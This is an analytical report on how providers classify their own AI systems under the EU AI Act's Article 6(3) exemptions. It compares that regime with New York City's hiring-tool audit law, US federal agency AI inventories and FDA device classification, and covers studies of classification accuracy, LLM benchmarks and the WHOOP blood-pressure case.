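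Article 6(3) exempts products that pose no significant risk of harm, then lists four conditions. The European Commission treats these conditions as the only ways to show low risk, though they could also be read as examples, and it wants authorities and providers to interpret them narrowly. A provider therefore can't argue that its product is harmless if it meets none of the four. A product that meets one may keep its exemption even if some risk remains, because nobody carries out a separate risk assessment. However, the Commission also wants the conditions read in light of the article's opening sentence, under which an exempt product must not materially influence decisions, so classification still involves some judgement about risk.

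### How far a provider can steer its tier

The provider's own description of its product counts as evidence at nearly every step. If the provider states an intended purpose that is not in Annex III, the product can't be high-risk under that annex, with narrow exceptions in the wording on biometrics and emergency services.

Suppose a company sells software that measures how similar two documents are. In its materials, the company discusses patents and contracts and consistently rules out hiring. The software is not high-risk, even though it would also work well for comparing a CV with a job description.

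The European Commission's draft limits a provider's ability to avoid high-risk classification by excluding uses in its terms of service. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant. Its terms prohibit use in hiring, but a demonstration on its website shows the assistant ranking ten CVs. The Commission considers such an exclusion insufficient when the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. Under the draft, if a provider presents its product as suitable for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

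The Commission's draft could be challenged in court because it uses foreseeability to help decide which uses fall within a product's intended purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that are outside the intended purpose but that the provider should expect. A provider whose materials never mention hiring could therefore argue that the Commission has stretched the definition of intended purpose. But without some rule like this, any company could keep a capable general product out of the high-risk tier by describing it vaguely.

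A provider that properly excludes hiring from its product's intended uses also shifts responsibility to its customers. Under Article 25, an employer that turns an AI office assistant into an applicant-ranking tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access, and under the July 2026 regulation it can be fined if it doesn't. But it owes no such help if it clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. The employer could then have to classify and test a product without knowing much about how it works.

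### Assessment after classification

Once a provider has classified its product as high-risk, separate rules in Article 43 determine how it must show that the product meets the requirements. The route depends on why the product is high-risk.

For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider follows internal control, which involves no notified body. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A vendor that honestly classifies its ranking tool as high-risk can therefore test and certify the tool without outside review before sale.

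A notified body can also assess biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) may choose between this and internal control. If the standards don't exist, or the provider applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The delay in writing the standards was one of the reasons legislators postponed the high-risk rules. If the standards still aren't ready when the rules start, biometric providers will have to use a notified body unless the Commission has issued common specifications to take their place. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

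Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law governing the product, with the AI Act's requirements added. A notified body that already reviews medical devices may also assess the AI requirements if it has shown the necessary competence, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a product is high-risk both as a regulated product and because Annex III lists its use, the procedure in the product law applies. Software for triaging emergency patients can fall into both categories, because it can be a medical device and its use is listed in Annex III.

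Toys show why it is important to keep the risk tier separate from the assessment procedure. EU law requires third-party assessment for certain toys but lets the manufacturer assess the toy itself if it applies harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, choosing self-assessment does not take an AI toy out of the high-risk tier. The toy still meets the second condition of the product route because the law subjects that kind of toy to closer scrutiny. If the procedure determined the tier, a manufacturer could leave the high-risk tier by choosing to assess its own toy.

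The July 2026 regulation made clear that a high-risk label does not by itself force a manufacturer to hire a notified body, after some manufacturers had feared it would. A manufacturer can still assess its own product if the sector's law allows it and the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### Records and corrections

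A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before launch and give the document to the authorities on request. The European Commission expects the document to state the product's intended purpose and explain why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the product does not profile anyone. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the product in an EU database. The Commission encourages customers to look up a product there before they buy it.

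In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop registration for exempt products and keep only the internal document, which its officials estimated would save providers about €100 per product. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, warning that the change would encourage providers to claim exemptions they weren't entitled to. Parliament and the member states kept registration, which the EU regulation calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They shortened the form, so providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the product or summarise why they consider it exempt.

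Losing the summary matters more than losing the list of countries. An entry still shows the product's purpose and the condition that the provider relies on, so a reader could notice if a provider claims that a tool "for ranking applicants" performs a narrow procedural task. If the stated purpose is "organising recruitment data", the reader has little information for judging the claim. Market surveillance authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but journalists, job applicants and competitors can't.

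The duties to document and register leave a larger gap, because they apply only to providers that accept that their product has an Annex III use and then claim an exemption. A provider that decides its product is outside Annex III altogether has to do neither, and nor does a manufacturer that decides its AI is not a safety component. A vendor that wants to avoid attention would therefore do better to call its ranking tool "career analytics" and deny that it is for recruitment than to claim an exemption. The denial is a weaker legal argument, but fewer people are likely to see it.

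Article 80 lets an authority overrule a provider, including one that has declared its product exempt under Article 6(3). The authority needs sufficient reason to doubt the exemption before it evaluates the product. An overruled provider must correct the product everywhere it has sold it in the EU or face a fine. If a provider never claimed an exemption, an authority would have to pursue it using general powers over products on the market, and would have no database entry to start from.

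If the Commission's AI Office supervises the product, a national authority that suspects a problem can ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Later dates and products already on sale

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the amending regulation took effect and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

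The postponement also lets more products avoid the rules. The Act covers a high-risk product launched before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the 2026 regulation, launching a single unit before that date exempts all identical units. If a vendor sells the first copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors of AI software tend to update it often, so how much they benefit from the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change.

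### The dispute over Article 6(3)

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such exemptions and treated every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. When Parliament and the member states added them during negotiations in 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, called the change a loophole. They objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They also expected companies and national authorities to interpret the exemptions differently, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage to those that decided doubtful cases in their own favour.

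Companies defend the exemptions as proportionate. Annex III describes uses broadly, so without Article 6(3) an interview scheduler would be subject to the same requirements as a tool that decides who gets an interview. Complying could cost a 50-person firm without a quality management system €156,000 or more in the first year, even if its software only compares calendars. Many companies hoped the exemptions would cover much more than schedulers. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for employers, concludes that the draft guidelines offer them only limited relief.

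Each side is right about different products. The scheduler is a convincing argument for exemptions. The civil society objection is strongest for small vendors, which can save money by under-classifying their products unless authorities catch more than half of those that do. But the dispute doesn't affect most tools that openly score people, because the profiling exception rules out any exemption for them.

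Tools that influence decisions without appearing to evaluate anyone are difficult to classify. The Commission treats a searchable database of CVs as exempt, and the Act's recitals list searching among preparatory tasks. But a recruiter who searches 2,000 CVs may read only the first 20 results. Sorting the results by date does not evaluate applicants, but sorting them by "relevance" ranks them, even if the vendor sincerely regards the product as a search engine. Vendors might describe both kinds of product in the same way, so an authority would probably have to test a product to tell which kind it is.

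The Commission can change the exemptions without new legislation. It may add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some Annex III products pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if there is similar evidence that this is necessary to protect people. No change may reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

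## How well organisations classify their own AI systems

To measure how well providers classify their products, researchers would need to compare the tiers providers chose with the tiers competent outsiders would choose. Errors in both directions would suggest confusion, while errors only towards the lower tier would suggest that providers want to avoid costs. There is little record of providers' choices under the EU AI Act, because its high-risk rules have not started to apply. The available evidence comes from trial runs of the Act, from outsiders who classified other companies' products, and from a New York City law under which employers have judged their own hiring tools since 2023.

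### Employees with a classification tool

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act's classification rules into a web questionnaire and tested it with employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first round, 11 employees each brought a real AI project, including a cybersecurity chatbot and software that detects fights in train camera footage. At least two researchers watched each employee answer the questions over a shared screen. In the second round, 67 employees used the tool alone while it logged their clicks.

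Ten of the first 11 answered a follow-up survey, and half of those ten agreed that they felt confident using the tool to classify a system without help, even though the researchers had been on hand to explain questions. In the second round, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question of whether another EU product law covers the system and requires a third-party assessment. To answer it, an employee has to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws.

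Schnitzer and colleagues did not score the answers against a correct tier, so nobody knows how many of the 67 were right. The 46 who reported no difficulty may include people who misread a question without noticing. In the first round, the researchers saw several misreadings that led to a wrong tier, though they did not count them. When asked about prohibited practices, some participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which tends to push the tier too high. The term "safety component" could cause errors in either direction. EU machinery law defines it differently from the AI Act, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it confidently and get the wrong answer.

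Only 9% of the second group opened an expert's contact details, although the group rated access to one as the most helpful kind of support. Most relied on definitions and worked examples. People seem to look for an expert when they know they are stuck, which doesn't help them catch mistakes they haven't noticed.

The employees probably made these mistakes more because classification is difficult than because they wanted to evade the rules, since choosing a low tier in a research exercise doesn't reduce anyone's compliance costs. They also worked without the company's lawyers and product-safety specialists. Small vendors would often have to do the same, but at a large manufacturer, specialists would normally review a classification before it became official. The study therefore probably overstates how often a large manufacturer's final classification would be wrong.

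### Accuracy on a draft of the Act

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) checked people's classifications against an answer key in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, and asked them to sort eight short descriptions of AI systems into the four tiers of a draft of the Act. Each person classified four systems using only the draft's text, then the other four using a decision tree of up to 12 questions. The researchers scored only the four "obvious" systems, such as a spam filter and a chatbot, which they had taken from the draft.

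The percentages in the paper correspond to small numbers of answers:

| Group | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background (7 people) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| Other backgrounds (9 people) | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |

The tree's apparent benefit was only two extra correct answers, which could reflect practice because everyone used the tree second. In *Tough Decisions?*, a shorter account of the same experiment, Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned as they went along. More strikingly, people who worked with AI misclassified about a third of the easy cases, even with the relevant articles in front of them.

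One of those cases was a system that recognises patients' emotions, which the answer key puts in the high-risk tier. Nearly half of the people who classified it with the tree chose a lower tier. But participants were using a draft of the Act, and Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the changes that legislators made to Annex III in the final version. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been defensible readings of the draft.

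Agreement between participants doesn't depend on an answer key. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Without the tree, alpha was 0.32 for the obvious cases and 0.23 for four harder ones, including a device that plays a sound to keep tired truck drivers on the road. The tree raised agreement on the obvious cases to 0.44 but lowered it to 0.09 on the hard ones. Its first question was whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights, and people answered it according to their own values. Several participants with ethics expertise tended to call every system prohibited.

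A vendor with money at stake would probably classify its system more accurately than these participants did. They spent an average of about a minute and a half on each case and had only a one-sentence description of it. The final Act also replaced much of the wording they struggled with. Still, they had nothing to gain from choosing a low tier, and they reached very different answers from the same text. A market surveillance authority that disagrees with a provider about a hard case therefore can't infer bad faith from the disagreement alone.

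### What 25.4% of German startups means

The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified other companies' products. It used a language model to collect 2,451 AI uses from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups. It then had five language models vote on the tier of each use and gave the results to two human reviewers. The reviewers could not settle the tier of 69 startups, and rated 142 of the remaining 559 (25.4%) as high-risk.

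The appliedAI Institute for Europe contrasts this with the European Commission's expectation of 5% to 15%. But the Commission's figure is a share of applications, while the Institute counted companies and gave each one the tier of its riskiest application. The Institute would count a startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones as one high-risk company, whereas a count of applications would show one high-risk application out of four.

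The difference is large enough to explain the whole gap. The startups had an average of 3.9 uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a startup with four uses had at least one high-risk use would be

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%.

A quarter of companies could be high-risk even if only 7% of applications were, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. In practice, a company's products are not independent, since a company that sells one hiring tool may well sell three. The Institute's totals are consistent with a high-risk share of anywhere from about 6.5% of all uses, if each high-risk startup has only one high-risk use, to about 25%, if all of its uses are high-risk.

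The reviewers ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions because the Commission had not yet explained them, and this makes the high-risk share too high. The 69 unclassified startups could raise or lower the share, to 33.6% of the 628 if all of them are high-risk or 22.6% if none are. The sample consists of young companies with AI at their core, many in health care, so it is weak evidence about AI in established firms.

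None of the 628 startups reported which tier it would have chosen for itself, so the 25.4% doesn't measure misclassification. The study is more useful for showing how a product's tier can depend on details outsiders can't see. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it schedules staff by expected customer numbers, but could be high-risk if it uses the employees' own characteristics. Software that analyses batteries could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. The provider knows these details, which outsiders often can't learn from its website. This is a good argument for letting providers classify their own products, but it also makes dishonest classification hard for outsiders to catch.

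An earlier study shows that much of the uncertainty came from the law itself. In March 2023, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) sorted 106 business systems under the drafts that legislators were still negotiating. It rated 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, and found one system that might be prohibited. The results varied by department. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

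The 40% figure is out of date, because the final Act has different criteria and the Commission has since published draft guidelines with worked examples. But some of the uncertainty in the study arose because it was unclear what counted as a safety component, and the employees whom Schnitzer and colleagues later observed struggled with the same term.

The 2023 study also assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk tier to be safe, whereas European officials thought most of the unclear systems would turn out to be low-risk. The study's assumption is reasonable for a large company facing a large fine. For a small company, the break-even calculation favours the cheaper tier, and the company can cite its doubt as a respectable reason for choosing it.

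### Language models as classifiers

If honest mistakes come from unfamiliarity with the law, a language model might prevent many of them. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study, the five-model vote matched the reviewers' final answer for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. In 55 of the 58 disagreements, the models rated a startup as high-risk and the reviewers placed it lower. The models never gave a lower tier to a startup that the reviewers considered high-risk. However, the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, and may have been less inclined to question a low rating.

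In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem but introduced another. They had a language model write 339 scenarios, each to fit a given tier, then asked a smaller model from the French company Mistral, which could look up the Act's articles, to identify the tier each scenario was written for. The relevant measures are how many of a tier's scenarios the model recognised and how often it was right when it assigned that tier.

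| Tier | Scenarios in the test | Share the model recognised | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model missed about one in eight high-risk scenarios and put 71% of the minimal-risk ones in too high a tier. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these errors. Davvetas and colleagues defined limited risk partly by Article 10 of the Act, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems, and no legal experts validated the labels. They also intended the test as a demonstration and used a small model and a simple set-up, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

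Stronger models do better on a broader test. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the Act, some on classification and others on duties and definitions, each with a checklist of points a correct answer must contain. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 satisfied every point on about 89% of the questions, whether it searched the web or used excerpts of the law. When the researchers added a long conversation beforehand and then told the model that its answer might contain hallucinations, its score fell to about 85% with web search but stayed about the same with the excerpts. Only two of five purpose-built assistants, made by companies and a university lab, consistently beat the off-the-shelf systems on the overall score, which also counts citations, brevity and speed.

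The two questions the systems failed most often were both about Article 6(3). One was whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The checklist required a clear "no", but the systems usually answered "not necessarily", and the grading model recorded a failure in 45 of 48 judgements. The other question, about software that detects patterns in past decisions, produced 43 failures. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. The cautious answer is arguably better, because the profiling exception can still make such a system high-risk. A provider that relied on the checklist's "no" could under-classify its product.

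So a good model can probably help a small vendor avoid many of the mistakes that participants in these experiments made. It would do less to prevent evasion, because it relies on the vendor's description of the product. A vendor could reword the intended purpose until the model returned a lower tier, then keep only the last version. But as competent advice becomes cheap, a vendor that chose an obviously wrong tier will find it harder to convince an authority that it misunderstood the law.

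### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a field test of self-classification for hiring tools. It effectively has two tiers, covered and not covered. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

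The department's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) sets out three conditions for a tool to be covered. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI; be used to make an employment decision or screen candidates; and "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. The city's rules define the last condition narrowly. A score counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

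Two employers can therefore buy the same ranking tool and classify it differently. An employer that lets the score decide who gets an interview must have the tool audited, while one that tells recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several does not. Under the EU AI Act, the tool would be high-risk for both employers. The New York test depends on how recruiters use the score, which the employer knows but an outsider can hardly observe. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the New York law covers them, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

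*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found that 18, or fewer than 5%, had posted audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because only employers that used covered tools owed an audit. If half of the 391 used covered tools, about 195 owed an audit and only 9% of those posted one, but if 5% used them, about 20 owed an audit and more than 90% posted one.

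An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, or may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It may have classified its tool correctly but failed to commission or publish the audit, which is a breach but not a misclassification. Or it may have put itself in the wrong tier, either by mistake because it misread "substantially assist", or on purpose by keeping quiet when it knew the law applied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit can't establish a violation when employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

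Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which hints that some employers classified their tools strategically. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and American employment lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may really have produced such even results, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover its tool. The researchers suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

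### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

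*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance blog RiskTemplate, reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city was catching about 6% of violations, even at companies selected for review. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations once the employers explain how they use their tools, and others may involve missing notices rather than a wrong decision about whether the law covers a tool. The figures are better evidence about the city's inspectors than about employers' honesty.

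According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. An employer that wrongly decides it is not covered neither discloses its use nor posts an audit, and it benefits equally from this silence whether or not the decision was honest. The city therefore has the least information about the employers it most needs to check.

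### Public agencies that classify themselves

US federal agencies have similar discretion over their own software. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, each agency decides which of its AI uses are "high-impact" and therefore need extra safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Like "substantially assist" in New York, "principal basis" depends on how much weight officials give the output. An agency can keep a use out of the stricter tier by describing a score as background information for a caseworker, and an outsider would need to know how caseworkers use the score to dispute that description.

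Agencies must also list their AI uses in public inventories. Critics can challenge an entry that labels a use as not high-impact, whereas they have nothing to challenge when a New York employer posts no audit. But an inventory contains only what the agency reports. A low count of high-impact entries is ambiguous, like a low count of posted audits. The agency may have few sensitive uses, may read the definition narrowly, or may have left some uses out.

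A 2026 state audit drew attention to New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The record could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting it better, and the city would need an independent count to know which.

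## How the FDA assigns device classes and what the manufacturer still decides

A US device manufacturer has much less freedom than a provider under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, because it mostly matches its product to a type the FDA has already classified. But the manufacturer still decides whether its software is a device, whether the device fits an exempt type, how to word the intended use, and whether a later change needs a new submission.

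### Classes and controls

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* defines the classes by how much control is needed for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. General controls apply to every device and are enough for Class I. They include registering with the FDA, listing the product, keeping records and following good manufacturing practice. Class II adds special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. A device belongs in Class III if too little is known to be confident that these controls would work, and the device supports life, is important for protecting health or could pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer of a Class III device needs premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence.

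The class definitions depend on how much is known about a device as well as how dangerous it is. The FDA can move a device from Class III to Class II once it has learned enough to write special controls for it, even if the device itself has not become any safer.

Most Class II devices need clearance through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most software that processes medical images is in Class II, whether or not it uses AI, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an introduction for developers by FDA staff.

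### Matching a product to a type

The FDA classifies types of device by regulation, with advice from panels of experts in each medical field. When a panel reviews a particular device, at least two voting members must have relevant clinical expertise and at least one must know the technology. Representatives of consumers and industry sit on the panel without a vote. The FDA publishes the panel's recommendation with a proposed regulation, takes public comments and makes the final decision.

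Each regulation describes a type of device and its intended use. The maker of a clinical mercury thermometer can look up "thermometer" in the FDA's database and find a regulation number, a product code and Class II, with little room for argument. Software is harder to match to a regulation. In *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the FDA answered a commenter who had asked about three programs that help radiologists. It said that software that marks suspicious regions of an image was probably a medical image analyzer, software that calculates a patient's risk of disease was probably a diagnosis aid, and software that ranks scans by how soon a radiologist should read them was probably a triage tool. Each type has its own regulation, even though all three could analyze the same scan.

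A manufacturer that can't find its device type, or finds two, can pay the FDA to determine the class through a 513(g) request, named after a section of the device law. The manufacturer describes the product, and the agency has 60 days to state the class and the requirements that apply. The answer is not permission to sell, and its accuracy depends on the manufacturer's description. Petrick and colleagues also recommend asking FDA reviewers before filing a 510(k) whether they agree with the proposed class. Both routes are voluntary, so they mainly help companies that want to get the class right.

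### The Class III default and the way out

New types of device start in Class III "regardless of the risks they pose", according to the FDA's *Reclassification* page, so the manufacturer of a low-risk one has to ask for a lower class. The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach to sensitive uses, keeping software for an unlisted use out of the high-risk tier.

A manufacturer asks the FDA to classify a new type of device through a De Novo request, which Congress created in 1997. At first the manufacturer had to file a 510(k) and have the FDA reject it, but since July 2012 it has been able to make the request directly. It must show that general controls, or general and special controls together, are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in Class I or II and writes a regulation for the new type. Only the first product of that type is a De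 Novo, as Petrick and colleagues explain, and later ones can use a 510(k).

The FDA has created several AI device types this way, including software that spots lesions during a colonoscopy. The first applicant pays for the evidence that establishes a category, and its competitors then get an easier route to market. The first applicant may still benefit if the FDA models the special controls on its product, because competitors must then meet requirements that it already satisfies.

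The FDA can also reclassify a whole type of device, on its own initiative or after a petition. The main AI example is medical image analyzers, which include software that points radiologists to possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay. These devices spent nearly 20 years in Class III. The FDA proposed moving them to Class II in June 2018 and published the final order in January 2020. The special controls require manufacturers, among other things, to show in testing that the software improves image readers' performance and to describe on the label the situations in which it may fail.

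One commenter wanted the FDA to add data collection after sale, periodic retraining for clinicians and quality checks. The FDA refused, partly because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, people may well blame the radiologist. The FDA's better argument was that it already had similar detection software in Class II and the evidence suggested that the two groups had similar safety profiles, according to *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices Into Class*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. If so, some manufacturers had spent years meeting Class III requirements for software no riskier than their competitors'.

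From 2013 to 2025 the FDA recorded 43 reclassifications, 33 to a lower class and ten to a higher one. The devices moved up included tanning lamps and surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse. The ratio is weak evidence that the original system set classes too high, as one would expect from a strict default. But it doesn't measure how often classes are wrong, because manufacturers have more reason to petition for a lower class than anyone has to petition for a higher one, and several of the downward moves involved old devices that had been in Class III for decades.

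### Whether the software is a device

A company never reaches the question of class if its software is not a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the legal definition, including certain software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
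2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

This exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. The agency can bring excluded software back under the device rules if it finds, after public notice and comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

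The FDA reads the third condition as requiring a choice of options, so software that gives a single answer fails it. In January 2026 the agency said it does not intend to enforce the rules on such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, though it is still legally a device. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", so the manufacturer also has to judge that. The FDA gives pairs of examples in which a small change brings the software back under its oversight.

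| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA oversight applies |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age and other conditions | Also analyzes brain scans |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |
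| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

Two of the pairs depend on how quickly the clinician must act. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act immediately is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation. The other pairs depend on the input, which an outsider can check fairly easily.

The fourth condition is much harder to check. A manufacturer can meet it with a plain-language account of how it built and tested the algorithm, including any AI, and what data it used. The software only has to be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so it can qualify even though a busy doctor may accept every recommendation without doing so. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, because the tier also depends on how much weight people give to a score.

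A company that concludes its software is not a device files nothing with the FDA, so the agency has no filing to examine. EU authorities are in the same position when a vendor denies that its product has a listed use.

Manufacturers also have some discretion, though less, over exempt device types. According to the FDA, about 572 types, or 74% of those in Class I, need no 510(k). The manufacturer decides whether its product fits one of these types and, if so, can start selling it. The product can lose the exemption if it has a different intended use from others of its type or relies on a fundamentally different technology, but the manufacturer judges this first too. The FDA does normally have a record of exempt devices, because they appear in its listing database under a product code.

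### WHOOP and the wording of claims

Software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" is also outside the device definition if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA chooses not to regulate low-risk wellness products even when they might legally be devices. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company may advertise that its app for tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", but it may not claim that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

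WHOOP makes a fitness band with a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day. In a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA told the company that it was selling an unauthorised device. WHOOP had argued that the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA replied that, despite the company's disclaimers, a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also pointed to the product's colour-coded gauge, to marketing that promised "medical-grade" insights, and to evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

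The FDA also said the feature was not low-risk. Someone with hypertension who sees a falsely low reading may put off treatment, and hypertension often has no symptoms to warn them.

In August WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The FDA then relaxed its position, although MedTech Dive reported that many industry experts had expected it not to. Its revised wellness guidance of 6 January 2026 lists among its examples of low-risk products a wrist-worn device that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse. The company must have validated the readings and must not mention diseases or diagnostic thresholds, claim medical-grade accuracy or tell users to take specific clinical action. On 17 June 2026 the agency closed the case with a second letter, the FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). Citing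 the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version, but it did not say that the feature had stopped being a device.

Both sides changed their positions, but the FDA changed more. In 2025 it argued that the measurement made the product a device, and in 2026 it accepted that the claims around the measurement could keep the product from being regulated as one. The danger it had described remains, since a falsely low reading can reassure someone even if the label never mentions hypertension. Validation should make such readings rarer, but the manufacturer's own testing can count as validation, and the FDA does not plan to examine products that fit the policy. One argument for the policy is that many people never check their blood pressure, and the new guidance lets a wearable suggest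 seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range.

WHOOP argued that its product was not a medical device. Nobody in the dispute questioned the class of blood pressure monitors, which the FDA set by regulation long ago and one company could hardly have changed. When an agency sets the tiers centrally, a company that wants lighter duties has much more to gain from staying outside the system than from disputing its tier, so the company and the agency argue over the definition of a device and the wording of claims.

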